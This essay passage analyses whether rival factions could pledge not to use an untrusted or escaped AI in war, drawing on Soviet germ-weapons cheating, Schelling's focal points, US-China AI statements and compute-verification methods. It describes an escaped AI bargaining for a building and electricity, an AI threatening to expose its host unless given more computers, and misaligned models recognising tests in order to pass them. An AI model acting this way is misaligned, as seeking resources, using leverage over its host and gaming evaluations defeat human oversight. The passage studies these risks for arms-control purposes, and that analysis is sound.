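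Kremlin papers in Hoffman's (2010) *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show how Moscow prepared for the questions it now expected. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had such weapons. A deputy foreign minister withdrew the suggestion and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective history of the programme. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to one another and to Gorbachev as well as to the world.

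Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev himself knew about the illegal programme while denying it to Western leaders. When Margaret Thatcher raised it in June 1990, Gorbachev replied that there were apparently facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction", according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). In those same years he made the military concessions that Kydd uses as his main example of how a state can prove its good intentions. The concessions were real, but they were poor evidence about what was happening in the laboratories. Likewise, a province that dismantled its missile launchers might still be using an AI.

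The cheating continued after it was exposed. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, mostly in private and without success. They had other business with Gorbachev, including the future of Germany, and may not have wanted to weaken him. Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

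In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, went to the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek. He was the manager who described mass production of anthrax at Compound 19. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the army and the KGB had lied to him about the deaths. In February of 1992 he told President George Bush that the American accusations were correct, and in May he said publicly that military work had caused the outbreak.

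That September Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to open its military biological sites. The three countries exchanged visits to some civilian sites but never agreed on rules for visiting the military ones, and the talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for the failure. The officials who had run the programme had kept their jobs, and Yeltsin lost interest; he seems to have thought that a decree would be enough. Western aid later opened the Biopreparat sites to outsiders, but three defence ministry laboratories stayed closed. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has gone back to saying that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

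### Why Moscow cheated

The decision papers are still secret, and the scientists who have talked lacked the clearance to see them, so any explanation involves some guesswork.

Zilinskas emphasises the ambitions of two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West's, largely because the state had suppressed genetics until 1964. He wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said, though the remark may be apocryphal, that nobody would pay him to develop ten drugs but everybody would support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov ran the old germ-weapons programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Ovchinnikov's warning that the Americans would turn genetic engineering into weapons helped both men. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military decisions to the defence ministry,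 and few people outside it knew enough to object.

A simpler explanation is that Moscow thought the Americans were cheating too. The KGB told Biopreparat's scientists this in mandatory briefings. The Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons centre in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. According to a theory that still circulates in Russia, the Americans had moved the work to universities and companies, which a tour of an empty building could not disprove.

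American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and germ weapons. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly carrying on. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the deceivers had been too clever. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the operation "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). Two years later Leitenberg judged that it had not influenced the decision to cheat. Soviet officials he interviewed gave him no reason to think so, he found no mention of it in the Kremlin papers he had seen, and Soviet intelligence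 never managed to locate the imaginary American programme. But those papers date from 1986 onwards, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

Fear probably made the programme easier to justify, but it does not explain the form the programme took. A frightened government had good reason to keep the British plan for on-site checks, which would have let its experts into American laboratories, although Soviet leaders disliked inspections of any kind. It also had reason to let the enemy know it could retaliate, as armies did with poison gas. The Soviet Union instead hid its germ weapons, so they could not deter an attack. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff wanted a surprise advantage in a war with the United States, and perhaps a way to offset China's larger population.

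The scientists and managers also had careers to protect. In July 1989, three months before Pasechnik defected, the head of Biopreparat was still promoting germ weapons to a Politburo commission as the poor man's atom bomb. Notes of the meeting list comparative costs of $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological.

In the ceasefire case, officers who want to work with the AI would have a similar motive to report that the province is already using one. The government could ask people whose budgets do not depend on the answer for a second opinion. It should also avoid bluffing that it has enlisted an AI itself to deter the province, because that would give people in the province who want to use one the evidence they need.

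### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the revelations, members of the convention tried to add the missing checks. A group of experts began studying methods in 1991, and from 1995 governments negotiated a protocol under which members would declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. In 2001 the United States rejected both the text and the negotiations themselves, which few governments had expected, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. American officials argued that the checks would not catch cheats and would let them claim a clean record, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported. They also thought visits would expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and of America's own defensive research. The members' review conference broke up on 7 December 2001, and they agreed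 only to meet again the following November, as Pearson (2002) recounts in *Return to Geneva*.

To put numbers on the first American objection, suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, and that a visit would expose a cheat one time in five. If a visit finds nothing, the government should lower its estimate only to about 26 per cent, and treating the result as proof of innocence would leave it worse informed than before. But ten such visits would expose a cheat 89 per cent of the time if their results were independent, and the Soviet programme had dozens of sites to visit and lasted for years. The results would not be fully independent, because a cover story that fools one team may fool the next. Even so, the visits of January 1991 made the visitors more suspicious despite finding no proof, so the American case against weak inspections seems overstated.

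No protocol has replaced the one that failed. The convention has 189 members but still no independent body to inspect them, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). The chemical-weapons treaty has had its own inspectors since 1997. A working group is meeting in Geneva in December 2026 to discuss how to strengthen the convention, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats that AI makes possible and attacks on farming and materials.

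### How far a hidden AI would be like this

The convention restrained only the governments that meant to keep it, but the United States lost little by complying. It had given up its germ weapons before there was a treaty, partly because its officials thought them of little military use, and it kept its nuclear weapons. For about seventeen years it was unknowingly at S in the payoff table, keeping the ban while the Soviet Union broke it. This was bearable because the Soviet Union never used the germs in war and risked nuclear retaliation if it did. A command that keeps its pledge while the enemy secretly uses an AI may have no comparable deterrent, and the AI, unlike the germs, would be in use the whole time.

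A breach of an AI pledge could also take much longer to come out. Émigrés, defectors, pathologists and relatives of the dead exposed the Soviet programme, and satellite images only supported what they had said. The Soviet Union needed tens of thousands of workers to make germ weapons, whereas a general who uses an AI to read the enemy's messages may need only a few technicians and an existing data centre. Suppose that 1,000 people know enough to expose a breach and that each has a one in 15,000 chance of doing so in any year. The first exposure would then take 15 years on average, about as long as it took for Pasechnik to defect. If only 20 people knew, it would take 750 years. Detection would therefore have to rely much more on technical checks.

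An accident might still expose the user. An AI that strays into other people's networks leaves traces, as Anthropic's model did when it broke into a security vendor's database. At Sverdlovsk, the wind helped lead investigators back to the building the anthrax came from, but an AI's traces may not lead them to its source. Even if they found the building, the officers there could say they were studying the AI to defend against it, much as officers at Compound 19 could cite its vaccine. A pledge that permits such research could require each side to announce it beforehand and say where it takes place, so that any undeclared work would be a breach whatever its purpose.

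The factions could also make it easier for people to report breaches. Pasechnik had somewhere to go, and the British believed him. A pledge could name neutral countries that will take in any officer or engineer who reports a breach, along with their family. This would help only if enough people knew about the AI for one of them to have doubts.

Unlike anthrax, the AI would know about the breach and could tell someone. It could threaten to inform the province unless the government gave it more computers, so the need for secrecy would give it leverage over the government hosting it. The province could not safely rely on such a tip, because an AI that wanted a second host would have the same reason to send one even if the government had kept its word.

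## What rule could both sides recognise, and what have governments promised?

The officers at Compound 19 could defend their work because whether the anthrax violated the germ-weapons treaty depended on its purpose, which outsiders could not see. The rule on poison gas was simpler, since an army that used any gas broke it, whatever its reasons. Two commands that wanted to pledge not to enlist an untrusted AI would do better with a rule like the one on gas, if they could find one.

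### Why "no gas" works as a limit

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling explained why enemies can keep to some limits they have never negotiated. He asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon as the time. The booth had no special merit as a meeting place, but each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that each side expects the other to choose because it stands out.

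Rivals also have to agree on an outcome that one of them likes less. Schelling tested this by asking pairs to name heads or tails, with a prize only if they matched. When the prize was the same either way, 36 of 42 people said heads. In another version, matching on heads gave one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the amounts. Sixteen of the 22 players who stood to gain more from heads chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who stood to gain more from tails. These 15 chose the smaller prize because their partner was most likely to say heads. On these figures, two random players would match about 76 per cent of the time with equal prizes and 58 per cent with unequal ones. A rule can therefore hold even if it favours one side, though unequal outcomes make agreement harder.

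"No gas" was an easier rule for both sides to recognise in the Second World War than "some gas". Schelling thought some partial limits might have made sense, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. But enemies who were barely communicating would have had to guess the same answers about how much gas was allowed, where and in what circumstances. A rule of "no gas" also gives an army a place to stop. If the limit were 100 shells a day and one side fired 110, the other would have no particular reason to expect it to stop at 110.

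Schelling made the same argument about nuclear weapons. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons works because both sides believe that nuclear weapons are different, and each knows that the other believes it too. The line does not depend on the amount of destruction, since a very small nuclear bomb can do less damage than a large conventional raid.

### How the nuclear line formed

That belief took time to develop. Nina Tannenwald traces its history in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they had to destroy the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons. Two years later, Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use them just as one would use a bullet. But protest movements, non-aligned governments at the United Nations and Soviet propagandists kept insisting that nuclear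 weapons were different from conventional ones. Tannenwald argues that American leaders at first worried only about the political damage of defying this opinion, and that their successors came to share it. She finds that by the Vietnam War, senior officials ruled out nuclear weapons without much serious study.

Other scholars think material interest explains most of this. The United States had a limited stock of bombs during the Korean War and wanted to keep it for a war in Europe. In 1967 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon found few good targets for nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and warned that large American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained such weapons from its allies. During the Gulf War of 1991, General Colin Powell had his staff study the use of nuclear weapons and learned that seriously damaging one armoured division in the desert would take a considerable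 number of small bombs. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers the word "tradition" to "taboo" and attributes it largely to governments' concern for their reputation.

Public opinion on nuclear use also looks more flexible than a taboo should be. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist group's bomb laboratory. About 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about 51 per cent preferred it when it was twice as likely to succeed.

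Tannenwald accepts that material factors mattered. But she replies that neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had nuclear weapons, and that American leaders feared some consequences, such as outrage among their allies, only because the norm existed. This answers part of the objection. The norm explains well why the line fell between nuclear weapons and all others, rather than between small bombs and large ones. But the United States never had to choose between respecting that line and winning a victory it badly needed. The AI in the ceasefire case offers the enemy's missile positions, which would be far more useful to a losing army than nuclear bombs seemed to Powell.

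### The trouble with the word "untrusted"

Distrust comes in degrees and depends on who is judging, unlike a nuclear explosion, which either happens or doesn't. Suppose a pledge bans any AI with more than a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. The government's engineers put one model at 7 per cent and the province's engineers put it at 13. If the government uses the model in good faith, the province will see a breach and may enlist an AI in response. More study might not settle the disagreement, since METR's reviewers could not rule out misalignment even with access to the developer's internal report.

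A ban on "untrusted" AI would let each side condemn its rival's best system and keep its own, because every advanced model has somebody who distrusts it. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that people are using them in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Chinese Communist Party probably sees the greatest danger in an American company that rushes out a new model under pressure from competitors and investors. Before talks in September 2026, China's state television attacked Anthropic in a post and demanded a distinction between genuine security threats and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress wants the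 two governments to negotiate such a definition, but concedes that either could always find a way to refuse one.

The closest equivalent of "no gas" would be no AI in war at all. Both sides would recognise a breach of that rule, but they would have to give up far too much. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists military uses that range from intelligence analysis and targeting advice to routine office work. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear and inspectors have long experience of policing it, whereas a single AI model can both advance science and help to kill people. The factions would have to look for a less obvious line that requires them to give up less.

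### Five possible lines

The table compares five rules. A breach counts as easy to recognise if both sides, knowing the facts, would agree that somebody had broken the rule. Finding out the facts is a separate problem.

| Rule | Would both sides recognise a breach? | What each side gives up | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from an AI that has escaped its developer's control | Usually, if nobody claims to run the AI | Very little at present | Persuade a company to claim the AI as its own |
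| No AI treated as a bargaining party | Yes if there is a written deal, hardly if there is only an understanding | Little, except the chance to buy a confession or answer a threat | Bargain through a go-between |
| No AI in command of weapons or independent computing resources | Often not for weapons, more easily for computers | A lot for weapons, little for computers | Appoint a commander or owner in name only |
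| No model that has failed an agreed outside test | Yes, if both accept the tester's result | More as the test gets stricter | Never submit the model, or train it to pass |
| A human decides on any use of force | Rarely, because the attack looks the same either way | Some speed | Have an officer approve whatever the AI proposes |

The ban on help from an escaped AI fits the opening case best, but it would need careful wording. Anyone who downloads an open model can change and run it without the developer's knowledge, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that almost all of China's models are open in this way. A literal reading of "escaped its developer's control" might therefore cover most of them. The pledge could instead refer to an AI that no identifiable person or organisation can shut down. But a government running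 its own copy of an escaped AI could truthfully say that it could switch that copy off, as Agent-4's hosts were told they could, so the ban would have to cover every copy of an AI that had escaped anywhere. It would still miss a developer's own misaligned model that had never escaped.

Governments could accept this ban today without giving up much, because nobody has reported such an offer. That would make signatures easier to get, but they would be weak evidence of how firmly anyone would keep the promise. The delegates of 1899 accepted the ban on gas shells partly because they didn't expect it to matter.

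A ban on bargaining with AIs would cover the exchange in the letter, where the AI wants a building and electricity in return for its help. But it would also forbid the payments for confessions that Redwood Research proposes, and an exception for them would raise the same questions as "some gas". The ban would be hard to keep if an AI threatened a city's power supply and the authorities wanted to discuss terms. It would not cover an AI that asked for nothing until the officers depended on it.

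The rule's limit on command is harder to define than its limit on independent computing resources. Armies already have weapons that steer themselves for part of their flight, so officers could argue endlessly over when an AI is "in command". A data centre whose owner has promised not to look at what its machines are doing is unusual, and ordinary military AI does not need one. The limit on computing resources would therefore deny the AI the resource most valuable to it while leaving armies nearly all the AI they already use. A faction could still put a loyal officer's name on the lease, so the pledge would have to require that the owner can inspect the machines and switch them off.

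An outside test would turn a matter of degree into a pass or a fail. Suppose that one model in ten is misaligned, and that the test fails 80 per cent of misaligned models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. A model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned. But if misaligned models can recognise the test and only 20 per cent of them fail, that chance is about 9 per cent, barely below the 10 per cent before testing. A rule that bans only models that fail also misses any model that nobody submits. Requiring every model to pass before use would fix that, much as the Hague convention of 1907 required a converted merchant ship to show that it was a lawful warship.

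Two enemies could not arrive at the same test by guessing, so they would have to negotiate one and choose a tester. Cai Cuihong, a researcher at Fudan University, favours exchanging evaluation methods but says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States defines alone. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports this view alongside those of other Chinese specialists.

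The rule that a human must decide on the use of force is the most simply worded of the five, and governments have done the most with it. But it would do little to prevent enlistment. The AI in the letter offers missile positions, and a human general would decide whether to fire on them, so the government could accept the entire offer without breaking the rule. A human decision also doesn't guarantee much thought. An officer who reviews 300 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each, and an outside observer can't tell whether the officer considered an attack carefully or approved it without thought.

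Small differences in clarity would add up during a long ceasefire. Suppose there are ten possible breaches a year. If the two sides have a 95 per cent chance of agreeing on each one under a rule about escaped AI, they have about a 60 per cent chance of a year without a dispute. If they have only a 70 per cent chance of agreeing on each one under a rule about "untrusted" AI, their chance of a year without a dispute is about 3 per cent.

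On these grounds, the best candidates are the ban on help from an escaped AI and the ban on letting any AI have computers that their owner cannot inspect and switch off. Both would require giving up little, and both would rule out the bargain in the letter. A pledge could include all five rules and treat a violation of any one as a breach. That would avoid the flaw in the mercenary definition, which excludes a fighter who fails to meet even one of its conditions, but each added rule would create more borderline cases and make the pledge less of a focal point.

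### What governments have said so far

Presidents Biden and Xi made the first statement of this kind in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate, although few reasonable people want to hand that decision to an AI. Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in other forums.

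According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two governments negotiated when and where to make the announcement, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The statement is therefore a pair of parallel declarations rather than a mutual pledge, in which each side promises to abstain as long as the other does. Each government presumably thinks it would be foolish to let an AI launch nuclear weapons, whether or not its rival does. If so, abstaining is dominant in the payoff table, and neither government has a temptation to resist. The statement is thus weak evidence that either government would give up an AI that it wanted.

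The talks behind the statement soon ended with the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. In July, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence. Two more meetings followed, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

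| Statement | What the governments said | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Whether an AI may assess a warning, choose targets or recommend a strike |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI must stay under human control, according to the Chinese account; both accounts announce a dialogue and a channel for incidents | What "control" means and what counts as an incident |
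| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions, and AI should not act alone in major ones, according to Bessent | What "involved" and "major" mean |

The two accounts of the September meeting use different names for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council announced an "AI" dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. This difference may be harmless, but the two governments have also used the same phrase to mean different things. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their statements after the May summit and finds that they did not mean the same thing by "strategic stability". A shared phrase can serve as a focal point only if both sides understand it the same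 way.

The American fact sheet does not explain what would count as an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not say how the governments would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

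The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, which Reuters reported and AsiaOne republished, he said both sides agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. These are three different limits. Suppose an officer launches an offensive and an AI then chooses, by itself, to attack a single lorry. That would violate a rule about any military decision but satisfy one about launching major operations. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, more than a week later, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

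None of the three statements provides for verification. Lonergan notes this about the September dialogue and channel, which also have no means of enforcement. The Lima statement is a single sentence of principle, and Bessent described no checks on the Shenzhen understanding.

Since 2014, a wider group of governments has met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on possible rules, but governments disagree over whether the rules should be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

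### Confidence-building or the start of a norm?

Lonergan classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other. They are meant to reduce the risk that an accident or a misunderstanding leads to war. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power. Similarly, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 gave their leaders a faster way to explain themselves without removing any missiles.

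Even on this modest reading, an incident channel could be useful in the enlistment dilemma. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, much as the British mistook the stray bombs on London for a planned raid. EconoTimes describes the planned channel as covering serious incidents with each country's own models, so an offer of help from an AI with no identifiable owner might not qualify. The two governments could agree to count such offers as incidents. Each would then have a reason to report an offer before the other could suspect it of accepting.

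Others want to build on these first steps. Sullivan calls the early contacts a foundation and notes that nuclear arms control took years to devise. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would extend the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed "red lines", because he thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. The language has already spread from nuclear weapons in 2024 to AI in general in September 2026 and military action in November, under two very different American presidents. MacCarthy and Schonander think deliberately pursuing such an expansion would be a mistake. They want experts to exchange technical methods without aiming at a treaty "or even shared norms", and would put off red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

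In Tannenwald's history, Eisenhower and Dulles knew there was a norm against nuclear weapons because it obstructed something they wanted to do. The same test can help judge between these readings. No public account yet describes Washington or Beijing giving up an AI system because of these statements, and Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with their competition. Lonergan's description therefore fits the evidence better for now. Repetition could still turn the phrase about human control into a norm, especially if protesters and smaller states hold the great powers to it, as they did with nuclear weapons.

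Even a strong norm of human control would not include the promise that the enlistment dilemma requires. All three statements concern what an AI may decide, and none mentions refusing help from an AI that people distrust. They also bind only the two governments. The province in the ceasefire case, companies and political movements have no place in the dialogue. After the May summit, Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which treats such groups as a danger to contain rather than as parties that could make a promise.

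Armed groups have made similar promises about other weapons. Since 2000, Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has persuaded dozens of them to sign a declaration giving up anti-personnel mines, because only states can join the treaty banning them. Signatories also agree to let the organisation check that they comply. A province could sign a similar declaration about AI, though monitors would need different skills to find a hidden model than to find a buried mine.

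## Could a side tell whether its rival was secretly using an untrusted AI?

Monitors would need to look for different signs depending on whether a rival was training a forbidden system, running one that already exists, or only acting on its advice. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and usually lasts for weeks or months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a small town. But one server with eight chips can run many of the large models that anyone can download, and it draws about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. A command that only wants advice may need no chips of its own, because the AI can run in another country and send its suggestions as text. Observers would then see only a general giving orders as usual.

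In the ceasefire case the AI already exists, so each command needs to know whether the other is hosting it or listening to it. The American and Chinese statements lack verification checks. Researchers have proposed many, but most focus on the large sites that training requires.

### What the proposed checks can detect

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying agreements on AI. They think inspectors could prevent the misuse of chips they already watch and keep track of newly made ones, but would struggle to find hidden chips. They assessed only the technology and set aside legal, commercial and political obstacles.

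| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that never reach a declared site | Feasible now, because few firms make them | Chips sold before the registry began |
| Location check | A registered chip that has moved | Early, and older chips may lack the security it needs | Shows where a chip is, not what it is doing |
| On-site inspection | Missing, added or altered chips | Usable now | Takes many people and covers only known sites |
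| Power monitoring | Large, steady electricity use | Usable if the power company helps | Small sites look like ordinary customers |
| Network monitoring | Data entering or leaving a declared site | Still research | Misses undeclared sites |
| Workload records | A computing job that differs from its description | Partly research | Misses undeclared sites and very small jobs |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, and who takes the AI's advice | Usable now | Few people may know |
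| National intelligence | Large sites, and sometimes messages and plans | In use | Loses sight of small sites |

A registry works best if it records chips from the factory onwards. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might still leave about a million unaccounted for.

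To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded signal and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within two thousandths of a second means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away.

How hard it is to find an unregistered site depends mostly on its size, which Koopmanschap and Barten measure in H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of rooftop cooler found on supermarkets and hospitals, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. One automated system for reading satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. Electricity records also become less useful below about 10 megawatts, because there are many more sites to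 check. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use about 0.1 megawatts too.

The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s. To enforce it, agencies would need to find clusters about one six-hundredth of the size that satellites find reliably. A cluster of 16 would be more than enough to run many of the models that a command might want to consult.

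Inspectors can learn more at a site they know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Cameras could cover some of the time between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends pointing them at the chips to show that nobody is adding, removing or altering any. The most demanding audits are not yet feasible. They would combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception.

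An inspector can check what the chips are doing by asking for a log of every job, rerunning a random sample and comparing the results. If 5 per cent of the logged jobs are forbidden work under false descriptions, a sample of 100 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are, the chance is about 10 per cent. A forbidden training run would probably take up a large share of a site's work, whereas a few questions to an AI adviser would not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world, which would make the log harder to falsify. Even a perfect log would show only that a government ran the model it named, not whether that model had aims of its own.

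People can report things that instruments don't detect. The draft treaty notes that a data centre involves researchers, operators, equipment sellers and the technicians who maintain its cooling. It expects some of them to become whistleblowers, because governments would sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. It also suggests that leaders describe reporting as a patriotic duty, but officers who believe the AI is saving their city might call it treason. A command that only takes advice from an AI may also need to tell far fewer people about it than Biopreparat told about its work.

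An intelligence service could also look for signs of the advice in the enemy's actions. Suppose the province normally anticipates one government operation in three, then anticipates six in a row. The odds against this being luck are more than 700 to one, but a human spy or a broken code would explain it as well as AI advice would. In the Second World War, German naval officers repeatedly investigated whether the Allies were reading their Enigma messages and decided that they were not. The Allies had helped mislead them by sending reconnaissance aircraft over convoys they had already located from the messages.

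### What an alarm is worth

Even a fairly good test raises many false alarms if cheating is rare. If 50 of 1,000 rivals are cheating, a test that catches 80 per cent of cheats raises 40 correct alarms. If it also flags 10 per cent of the 950 honest rivals, it raises 95 false ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, are then correct. A pass is more reliable, since only about 1 per cent of the rivals who pass are cheating.

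What an officer should conclude from an alarm also depends on how suspicious they already were. An officer who thought before the test that there was a 30 per cent chance of cheating should put it at 77 per cent after an alarm. Two officers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same report without either making a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

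Each side has to decide whether an alarm releases it from a mutual pledge. With the payoffs used so far, a 30 per cent chance that the rival has enlisted the AI is above the tipping belief of 0.19 at *q* = 0.12 but below that of 0.56 at *q* = 0.2. A command that thought the AI only moderately dangerous (*q* = 0.12) would therefore enlist it after a single alarm, even though its rival would have been honest seven times in ten. The rival's monitors might then detect a real breach, which would give the rival a reason to enlist the AI too.

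Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If two honest sides each test the other every month, the first false alarm comes after about five months on average, and they have an 8 per cent chance of a year without one. Under a grim trigger, that alarm would end the pledge. The commands could instead wait for alarms from two independent tests, which would raise the chance that the alarms reflect real cheating from 30 to 77 per cent. But they would then miss 36 per cent of cheats and might give those cheats more time with the AI. Demanding an inspection after the first alarm would be safer, if the accused side allows one.

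### Why an honest side might refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections often reveal too much. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, the two states cannot make a deal.

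The payoffs at *q* = 0.05 illustrate this. The province gets 0.5 if it enlists the AI unnoticed, −0.45 if the government finds out at once and enlists too, and 0 if both abstain. Inspections deter it if they catch a breach at least 53 per cent of the time. Suppose that inspectors would have to enter bases where the province hides its missile launchers to catch more than 40 per cent of breaches. The province would have to refuse them entry, even if it had no AI. If it moved its computers to a site with no other secrets, it might safely accept inspections that catch 70 per cent of breaches, and a deal would be possible.

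Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein's government still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and this failure contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count without inspections, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

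Refusing an inspection is weak evidence of cheating if honest sides also have secrets to protect. Suppose an alarm has already raised the chance of cheating to 30 per cent, and 80 per cent of cheats would refuse an inspection. If 20 per cent of honest sides would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to 63 per cent, which is enough to make the other side enlist even at *q* = 0.2. If half of honest sides would refuse, it raises the chance to only about 40 per cent.

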